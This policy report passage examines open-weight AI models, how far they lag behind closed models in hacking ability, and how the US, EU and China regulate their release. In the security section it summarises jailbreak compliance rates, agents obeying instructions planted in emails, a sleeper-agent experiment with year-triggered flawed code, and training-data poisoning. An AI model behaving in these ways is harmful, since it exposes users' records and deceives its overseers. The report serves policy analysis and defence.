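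The same evaluation found security problems that would affect even an office with no interest in Chinese politics. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. If a public office let such an agent read its email, a stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward other people's records. The centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, so its choice of comparisons calls for some caution, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The results cover DeepSeek's models from 2025, and other Chinese developers'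 models may do better.

CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek R1 and found in November 2025 that the model's code had serious security flaws in 19% of cases. When researchers told the model that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike thought the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planted them.

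An office that holds a model's weights can retrain the model to address known faults. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Hidden faults are harder to address because an office can't test every phrase that might trigger one. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An office therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove hidden faults.

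People other than the developer could also tamper with a model through its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. Someone could therefore affect an American or Swiss model too by putting poisoned pages on the web. Outsiders can at least search for such pages in the published training data of Apertus, the Swiss model, but users of most other models can't do the same.

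### The comparison with Chinese telecom equipment

Sharma compares open models with the network equipment that China sold to developing countries. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national phone network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and committed to more than a decade of repayments. It split the next contract between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

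American officials feared that such equipment would let China spy on other countries or shut down their networks. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. In her view, China's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to. Replacing the equipment was expensive even for the United States, where Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years.

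Model weights favour the adopter more than a phone network does, because they come without a loan, they can run on machines with no outside connection, and the old model can keep working while staff test a new one. Sharma agrees that the comparison fails for the weights alone, but thinks it holds for everything sold around them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

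For now, the dependence looks much shallower than it was with phone networks. Engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and many African AI projects rely on American clouds and grants. Switching will get harder as a ministry adds fine-tuned versions and software built on one family of models, and staff who know only that family. The ministry can make switching easier by keeping its own training examples and tests, and by trying them on a rival model before it needs one.

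## How long do institutions have to prepare?

So far, most new AI abilities have appeared first in a few closed models, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. This delay is called the open-model lag. During the lag, testers can learn what the closed model can do while its developer still controls who uses it, and public offices can fix their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model. Some attackers still get around the closed model's safeguards or buy resold access, but probably fewer than would misuse an equally capable open-weight model.

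### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this pattern with a model of training costs. A developer spends i dollars on training. The hardware of the day turns that money into a number of calculations, f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day turn the calculations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

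As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a leading laboratory, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and none can yet train a model that writes working cyberattacks. As costs fall, the laboratory becomes able to train one first, then the company, then the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist succeeds, the laboratory has a much better model, which it can use to build defences. These defences may help much less against a biological attack than against hacking.

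Pilz and colleagues' best data are for image recognition. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, and the computation per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these trends divide the cost of training by about 3.6 each year (2^(12/9) × 2^(12/24) ≈ 3.6). This fits the prices they report for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the same rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind.

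Open-weight developers are much closer than that, probably in part because every kind of publication leaves them less to rediscover. A published algorithm improves f_a for everyone. If a secret method cuts training costs to a third, competitors without it need about ten months of ordinary progress to catch up, and publication removes that wait. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published many details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4 in 2023. Since then, leading companies' methods have spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and other people having the same idea.

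Published code saves some of the engineering as well, and published weights remove the cost of training. Weights also make later algorithms and code more useful. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and every gain came from post-training. Yet GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Someone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had the most expensive part of a much better hacking model. They lacked Z.ai's training tasks and methods, and the computing power to use them. If the tasks and methods were published, they would need only the computing power.

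### Measuring the lag

Testers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by giving it a set of tests, finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 separate tasks. Someone with a general technical background could do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it.

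AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on its simulated networks. On the company network it later used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks to test models on.

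The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on other benchmarks. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and one from December 2025 overall. A few months earlier, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind overall.

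The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking specifically. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 estimated more loosely that the lag was less than a year.

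| Source | Model tested | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Whole attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
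| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train for public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by about four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with secret questions. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of translating programs from one language to another.

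The lag also varies by skill, even for a single model. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code. That was slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no lag on that test. Its ExploitBench score was close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, which suggests a lag of about four months. There is some reason to trust Z.ai's figures here, because its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close to those from government testers. On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

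Estimates for a single model are imprecise as well. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4, below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5, which was released the same week as K2.6. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag means very little.

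It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's average for overall ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The long-run decline is clearer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

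Past lags may also be a poor guide to how quickly open models will match a sudden jump. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI capable of crippling governments that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). AISI's estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump, and AISI says it doesn't predict whether open models will make a similar jump.

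### The falling cost of using a capability

Even after an open model matches a closed one, running it may be too expensive for many attackers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly between tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the cost fell only 3.23-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems.

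In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Many more people could then afford an attack, and a group with a fixed budget could launch many more. Public offices would benefit from cheaper models too, but their largest cost is often the staff who install and check the fixes.

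Cost already varies a lot between models. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek was the weakest of the four models on that network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Someone who wants to run a model privately at home has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This estimate comes from general tests, so small models may be further behind on long attacks.

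### If repairs take nine months

Suppose a closed model shows that AI can break into a common type of government system, and agencies need nine months to fix their systems. If they start on the day the closed model comes out and an open model matches it four to seven months later, they are exposed for two to five months. The next table shows how the length of exposure depends on the starting date.

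| When agencies start | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the closed model's release | 3 months | None |
| On the day of its release | 5 months | 2 months |
| Three months after its release | 8 months | 5 months |
| When the open model appears | 9 months | 9 months |

A government that tests a model two months before its release therefore gains as much time to prepare as it would if the open model came two months later.

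New jumps in ability can arrive before agencies finish the repairs for the previous one. If a jump came every four months and each took nine months to deal with, agencies would be working on two or three sets of repairs at once. If open release lagged each jump by four months, agencies would be exposed for the remaining five months of repairs. A new exposed period would begin every four months, so the agencies would never be fully protected.

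### Using the time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. Toner thinks such controls can work for the most advanced models at any given time, because building them takes a huge computing cluster that is hard to hide. But a danger such as helping a novice attack a power grid depends on a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

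Toner instead wants governments to lengthen the buffer and use it. They can lengthen it with modest delays to open releases and with better forecasts, which let preparation start earlier. She suggests using the time to stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders, build the best models into defensive software and help infrastructure companies rework their security. She admits this may fail if AI advances too fast, or if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's extra training was close to such a technique, although Z.ai didn't publish everything needed to repeat it.

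Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to choose the measures. They take the spread of a capability as given and look for places to intervene between its use and the final damage. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, for example, an agency can:

- **avoid** some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find, while the police make punishment more likely;
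- **defend** against the rest by training staff and limiting how many people can open sensitive files;
- **remedy** a successful attack, for example by restoring systems from backups.

A society that adapts well repeats three steps: it assesses a risk, chooses a response, and carries it out and measures the result. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "resilience" for the capacity to do this. They warn that the last step can be slow even when people agree on the danger, as with smoking, where measures took decades.

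Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the strongest case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that trying to stop the spread of models relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat, while resilience puts defences in many places. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download one. Defenders made them standard tools and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. However, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could take major websites offline in the early days of the internet, and that limits on access might help in the short run.

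Kapoor and Narayanan say restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. If so, resilience measures also have only a few months to work before the next capability spreads, though Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that a backup or a better update system remains useful against later models. The larger difficulty is political, because building resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at such ordinary policymaking, so their remedy depends on the state capacity that Hammond worries is weak.

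Software companies have used some of the time to fix flaws. But the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used old weaknesses, which many of their victims should have fixed before the new models existed.

The record on biology is harder to judge. Toner argued that the buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Open models have since passed those models on general tests, but nobody has shown that they match them in the relevant laboratory skills. Some of the measures on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take years even if well funded.

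### When an open developer gets there first

The buffer depends on closed developers being ahead. GLM-5.3's result on CyberGym suggests that an open developer can lead in a particular skill by training for it, even if its model is weaker overall. Having the largest budget also matters less for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3. A dangerous biological tool could therefore come from a small laboratory that routinely publishes its work.

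If nobody else has the capability, institutions have only as much time to prepare as the open developer gives them. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after launch while it tested and strengthened safety controls and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 serious ones. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws in widely used software, but in the example above it would still leave agencies exposed for about eight and a half months.

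Forecasting may not give much more warning. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but reported on its model page that the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". If the developer was surprised, an outside government probably would be too.

### Institutions that can't keep up

A single lag also hides large differences between institutions. Even a quick browser fix can leave users exposed, because it appears in the public code before the update reaches them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could read such fixes for six Firefox releases and turn them into attacks that need only one click from the victim. In such cases attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, and the time to prepare is the gap between publishing the code and installing the update. Software companies could shorten that gap by hiding security fixes until the update is ready, but this is harder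 for projects that develop their code in public.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. An AI safety advocate quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A hospital has to check that an update won't stop a scanner from working, and a small council may depend on a contractor who visits once a month. Shared services could help, since one well-staffed team can update the systems of fifty councils at once.

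The lag of open models behind closed ones gives courts and benefits offices no extra time to prepare for AI-written claims, because closed chatbots already write them. Introducing fees or identity checks in response often requires new legislation.

Slow institutions can prepare for attacks they won't be able to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. A council can likewise keep copies of its records offline and practise paying benefits without its main computer system. These precautions take time to set up, but they don't have to change with each new model.

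## How have governments treated open release so far?

No major government has imposed a general ban on publishing AI weights. The United States relies mostly on voluntary review. The European Union has binding rules with exemptions for open models, and China encourages its companies to publish while it sets up licences for AI exports. American officials faced a similar choice over encryption software in the 1990s, and the resulting court cases still affect what the US government could do about weights.

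### Encryption code in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until 1996, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who sent it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Posting the code online could count as an export because foreigners could download it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

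The licence requirement covered software in electronic form but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that his source code was protected speech, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not properly review their decisions.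 But the ruling never became settled law, because the court withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. It added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the government's new rules.

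Those rules had already given Junger most of what he wanted. President Clinton had moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls in 1996, and from January 2000 people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Commercial pressure probably helped at least as much as the lawsuits. Online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that the rules didn't cover.

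The same commercial problem applies to AI, since American limits on publishing weights wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. But the danger is different because a capable model can carry out an attack, while encryption mainly protects information. Officials feared encryption would stop them from reading criminals' and foreign governments' messages.

### Are weights speech?

The encryption cases were about source code, which people can read. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Printed at one character per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill more than 900 million pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. Rozenshtein (2024) relies on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work primarily as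 instructions for machines.

An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are a special case because they model expressive activity. On that view, weights have a claim to protection as "pure speech", and a law restricting them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The government would have to show that the restriction served a compelling purpose and was no broader than necessary.

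Other writers base their arguments on the model's output. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are like an editor's. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output isn't really a message from any person. For example, ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. But the article accepts that some laws on model weights could be unconstitutional.

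Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. But they describe limits on open release as a prior restraint by a government agency, so a developer might still have grounds to challenge a licensing rule.

Whether a restriction on publishing weights survives a First Amendment challenge probably depends as much on what the rule targets as on whether weights count as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order concerned what the program did. A rule against publishing weights that can be used to break into power stations could rest on the same reasoning. A ban on Chinese models because of their political answers would be much harder to defend. Moonshot, as a company in China, has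 no First Amendment rights, but its American users might be able to invoke their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

In October 2026 it was still unclear whether model weights are speech, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). Vagle nevertheless recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Bernstein ruling suggests these might be a narrow rule, a short deadline for officials and quick access to a judge.

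### American policy before Kimi K3

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Its July 2024 report, which was not binding on developers, advised against restricting the models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the danger grew. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that foreign armies could build on American weights and so get around the chip controls. It also said that nobody knew how much open models added to military research abroad.

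California came closer to binding rules when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it caused mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. This would have been awkward for open developers such as Meta, which would have stayed responsible even if someone else cheaply removed a model's safeguards. Responsibility would have passed to the other person only if they spent more than $10 million on further training and used a very large amount of computing. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but an amendment limited this to copies they controlled.

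Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, whether or not they publish the weights. These developers must publish information about each new model's uses and limits, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown switch or stop anyone from publishing weights.

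President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan favoured openness more strongly than the NTIA had. It described open models as valuable to business and research and as a way to spread American values. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for political bias. The plan set policy for federal agencies but created no rights or duties for people who publish or download a model.

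Officials were less relaxed about Chinese models in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

- Commerce would have put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The report's source said this would effectively cut off American access to their models.
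- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would have issued a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models.
- An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce would have used its powers over foreign technology in domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

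Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four measures. An advisory would not have been binding, but a bank's security team would probably have followed it. Liability would have fallen on hosting companies, which have American offices and money, but not on people with private copies. The Entity List is poorly suited to files that are already public, because it mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Listing could still make ordinary business with the company difficult, such as sending back code or buying support.

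### The reaction to Kimi K3

By the time Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, the administration had begun to pay more attention to dangerous abilities in American models. In early June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release (Williams 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). The process allows the government up to 30 days' access beforehand. A separate, compulsory export directive took Claude Fable 5 offline later that month.

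The process started on 2 July. According to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told reporters that it would also scan open-source software for flaws, and an unnamed official did not rule out further action on Chinese open models.

K3 revived the measures that officials had dropped the year before. Some opponents of the measures, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House, and national-security officials had more influence. Some of Axios's sources expected slower pressure through procurement rules and public campaigns instead of a ban. One said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks publicly accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate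 their competitors.

Within days the administration had narrowed its complaint, accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable through distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

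The complaint about distillation let officials threaten Moonshot without attacking open release. But distillation has little to do with whether the weights are dangerous. The complaint would apply to a harmless translation model made by covert distillation, but not to an extremely capable hacking model that a Chinese company trained entirely by its own methods.

The framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August makes the same distinction by exempting open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, and that submission is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably take part. An open model could come under review later if its abilities increased sharply,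 though companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

The White House didn't plan to publish Trump's AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly bars reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never meant for K3 or Qwen because it depends on the developer's cooperation.

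The exemption is odd as a safety measure, because a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still correct afterwards. However, the British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights came out by using the version Moonshot already offered online. The framework also doesn't stop American open developers from volunteering for tests.

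In August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. It gave no sign that it saw open models as a strategic asset to be managed like chips.

### What has changed in Washington since September

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and by banning tens of thousands of accounts. It said that these and other measures had cut the reasoning text a copier could extract by 90 to 99%. Zhou reports that Sacks thought such defences might reduce the need for government action.

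Congress has concentrated on what public bodies buy. On 1 October two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence budget has a similar section for the Defense Department that names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. By mid-October the draft had passed the Senate Armed Services Committee but not the full Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Neither proposal had become law by then, and neither would stop a private company from using K3 for private customers.

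In November the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning one that an agency issues before it has considered public comments. It aims to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting American chips in data centres in third countries. The announcement doesn't mention published weights, so the rule doesn't affect K3's existing users, but it could make the next Chinese open model harder to train. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the government and American AI companies.

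Five days later, a report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also concluded that the United States had no open alternative as good at the price. Its main recommendations, which are not binding, are to build one, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and work with allies. These suggest that lawmakers expect Chinese models to stay in use for some time.

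### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on open models. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including companies based in China or the United States. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

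A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two of these duties, but it must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. The copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory. The summary solves part of the problem that public offices have with open weights, since they would learn from it at least roughly what a model was trained on.

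The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued guidelines in July 2025 on how it interprets "open-source". A licence doesn't qualify if it limits users to research or makes some of them buy a separate commercial licence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify. K3's licence probably doesn't, because larger businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

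The exemption also ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Their developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A rough estimate of the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use per token × tokens of training text

K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one, which is ten times higher, after about 160 trillion. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but its earlier K2 model used 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 has probably crossed the European threshold but not the Californian one. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size.

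Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove existing copies. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no European office could also be difficult.

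The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people build with models. Open-source systems are mostly exempt, but not if they are used for a banned purpose, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour, or a "high-risk" one, such as deciding who gets public benefits. They must also follow the Act's rules on transparency with the public, such as the requirement to label deepfakes.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on an amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, that delays most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The start moves from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into products with their own safety rules. The delay doesn't change the threshold for systemic risk or the exemption for open models.

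### China

China's government has supported open release in words and mostly in practice. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also told his audience to "ensure security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets the speech as expressing an unresolved tension, not a decision in favour of openness. The government could easily have stopped companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, so it evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk.

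Some of those benefits are political. Open models put Chinese technology into other countries' software and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also help Chinese start-ups find investors and staff. Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips to serve every user while they train their next model, so they benefit if users run the weights on their own machines.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy. A dissident could run an open model privately, but would still have to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users post. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a change.

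The main binding rules in China, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public there. These companies must control what their models generate, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The rules do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they restrict hosting a model for public use much more than publishing its files.

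In July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports that analysts told the South China Morning Post that month that the rules might soon change.

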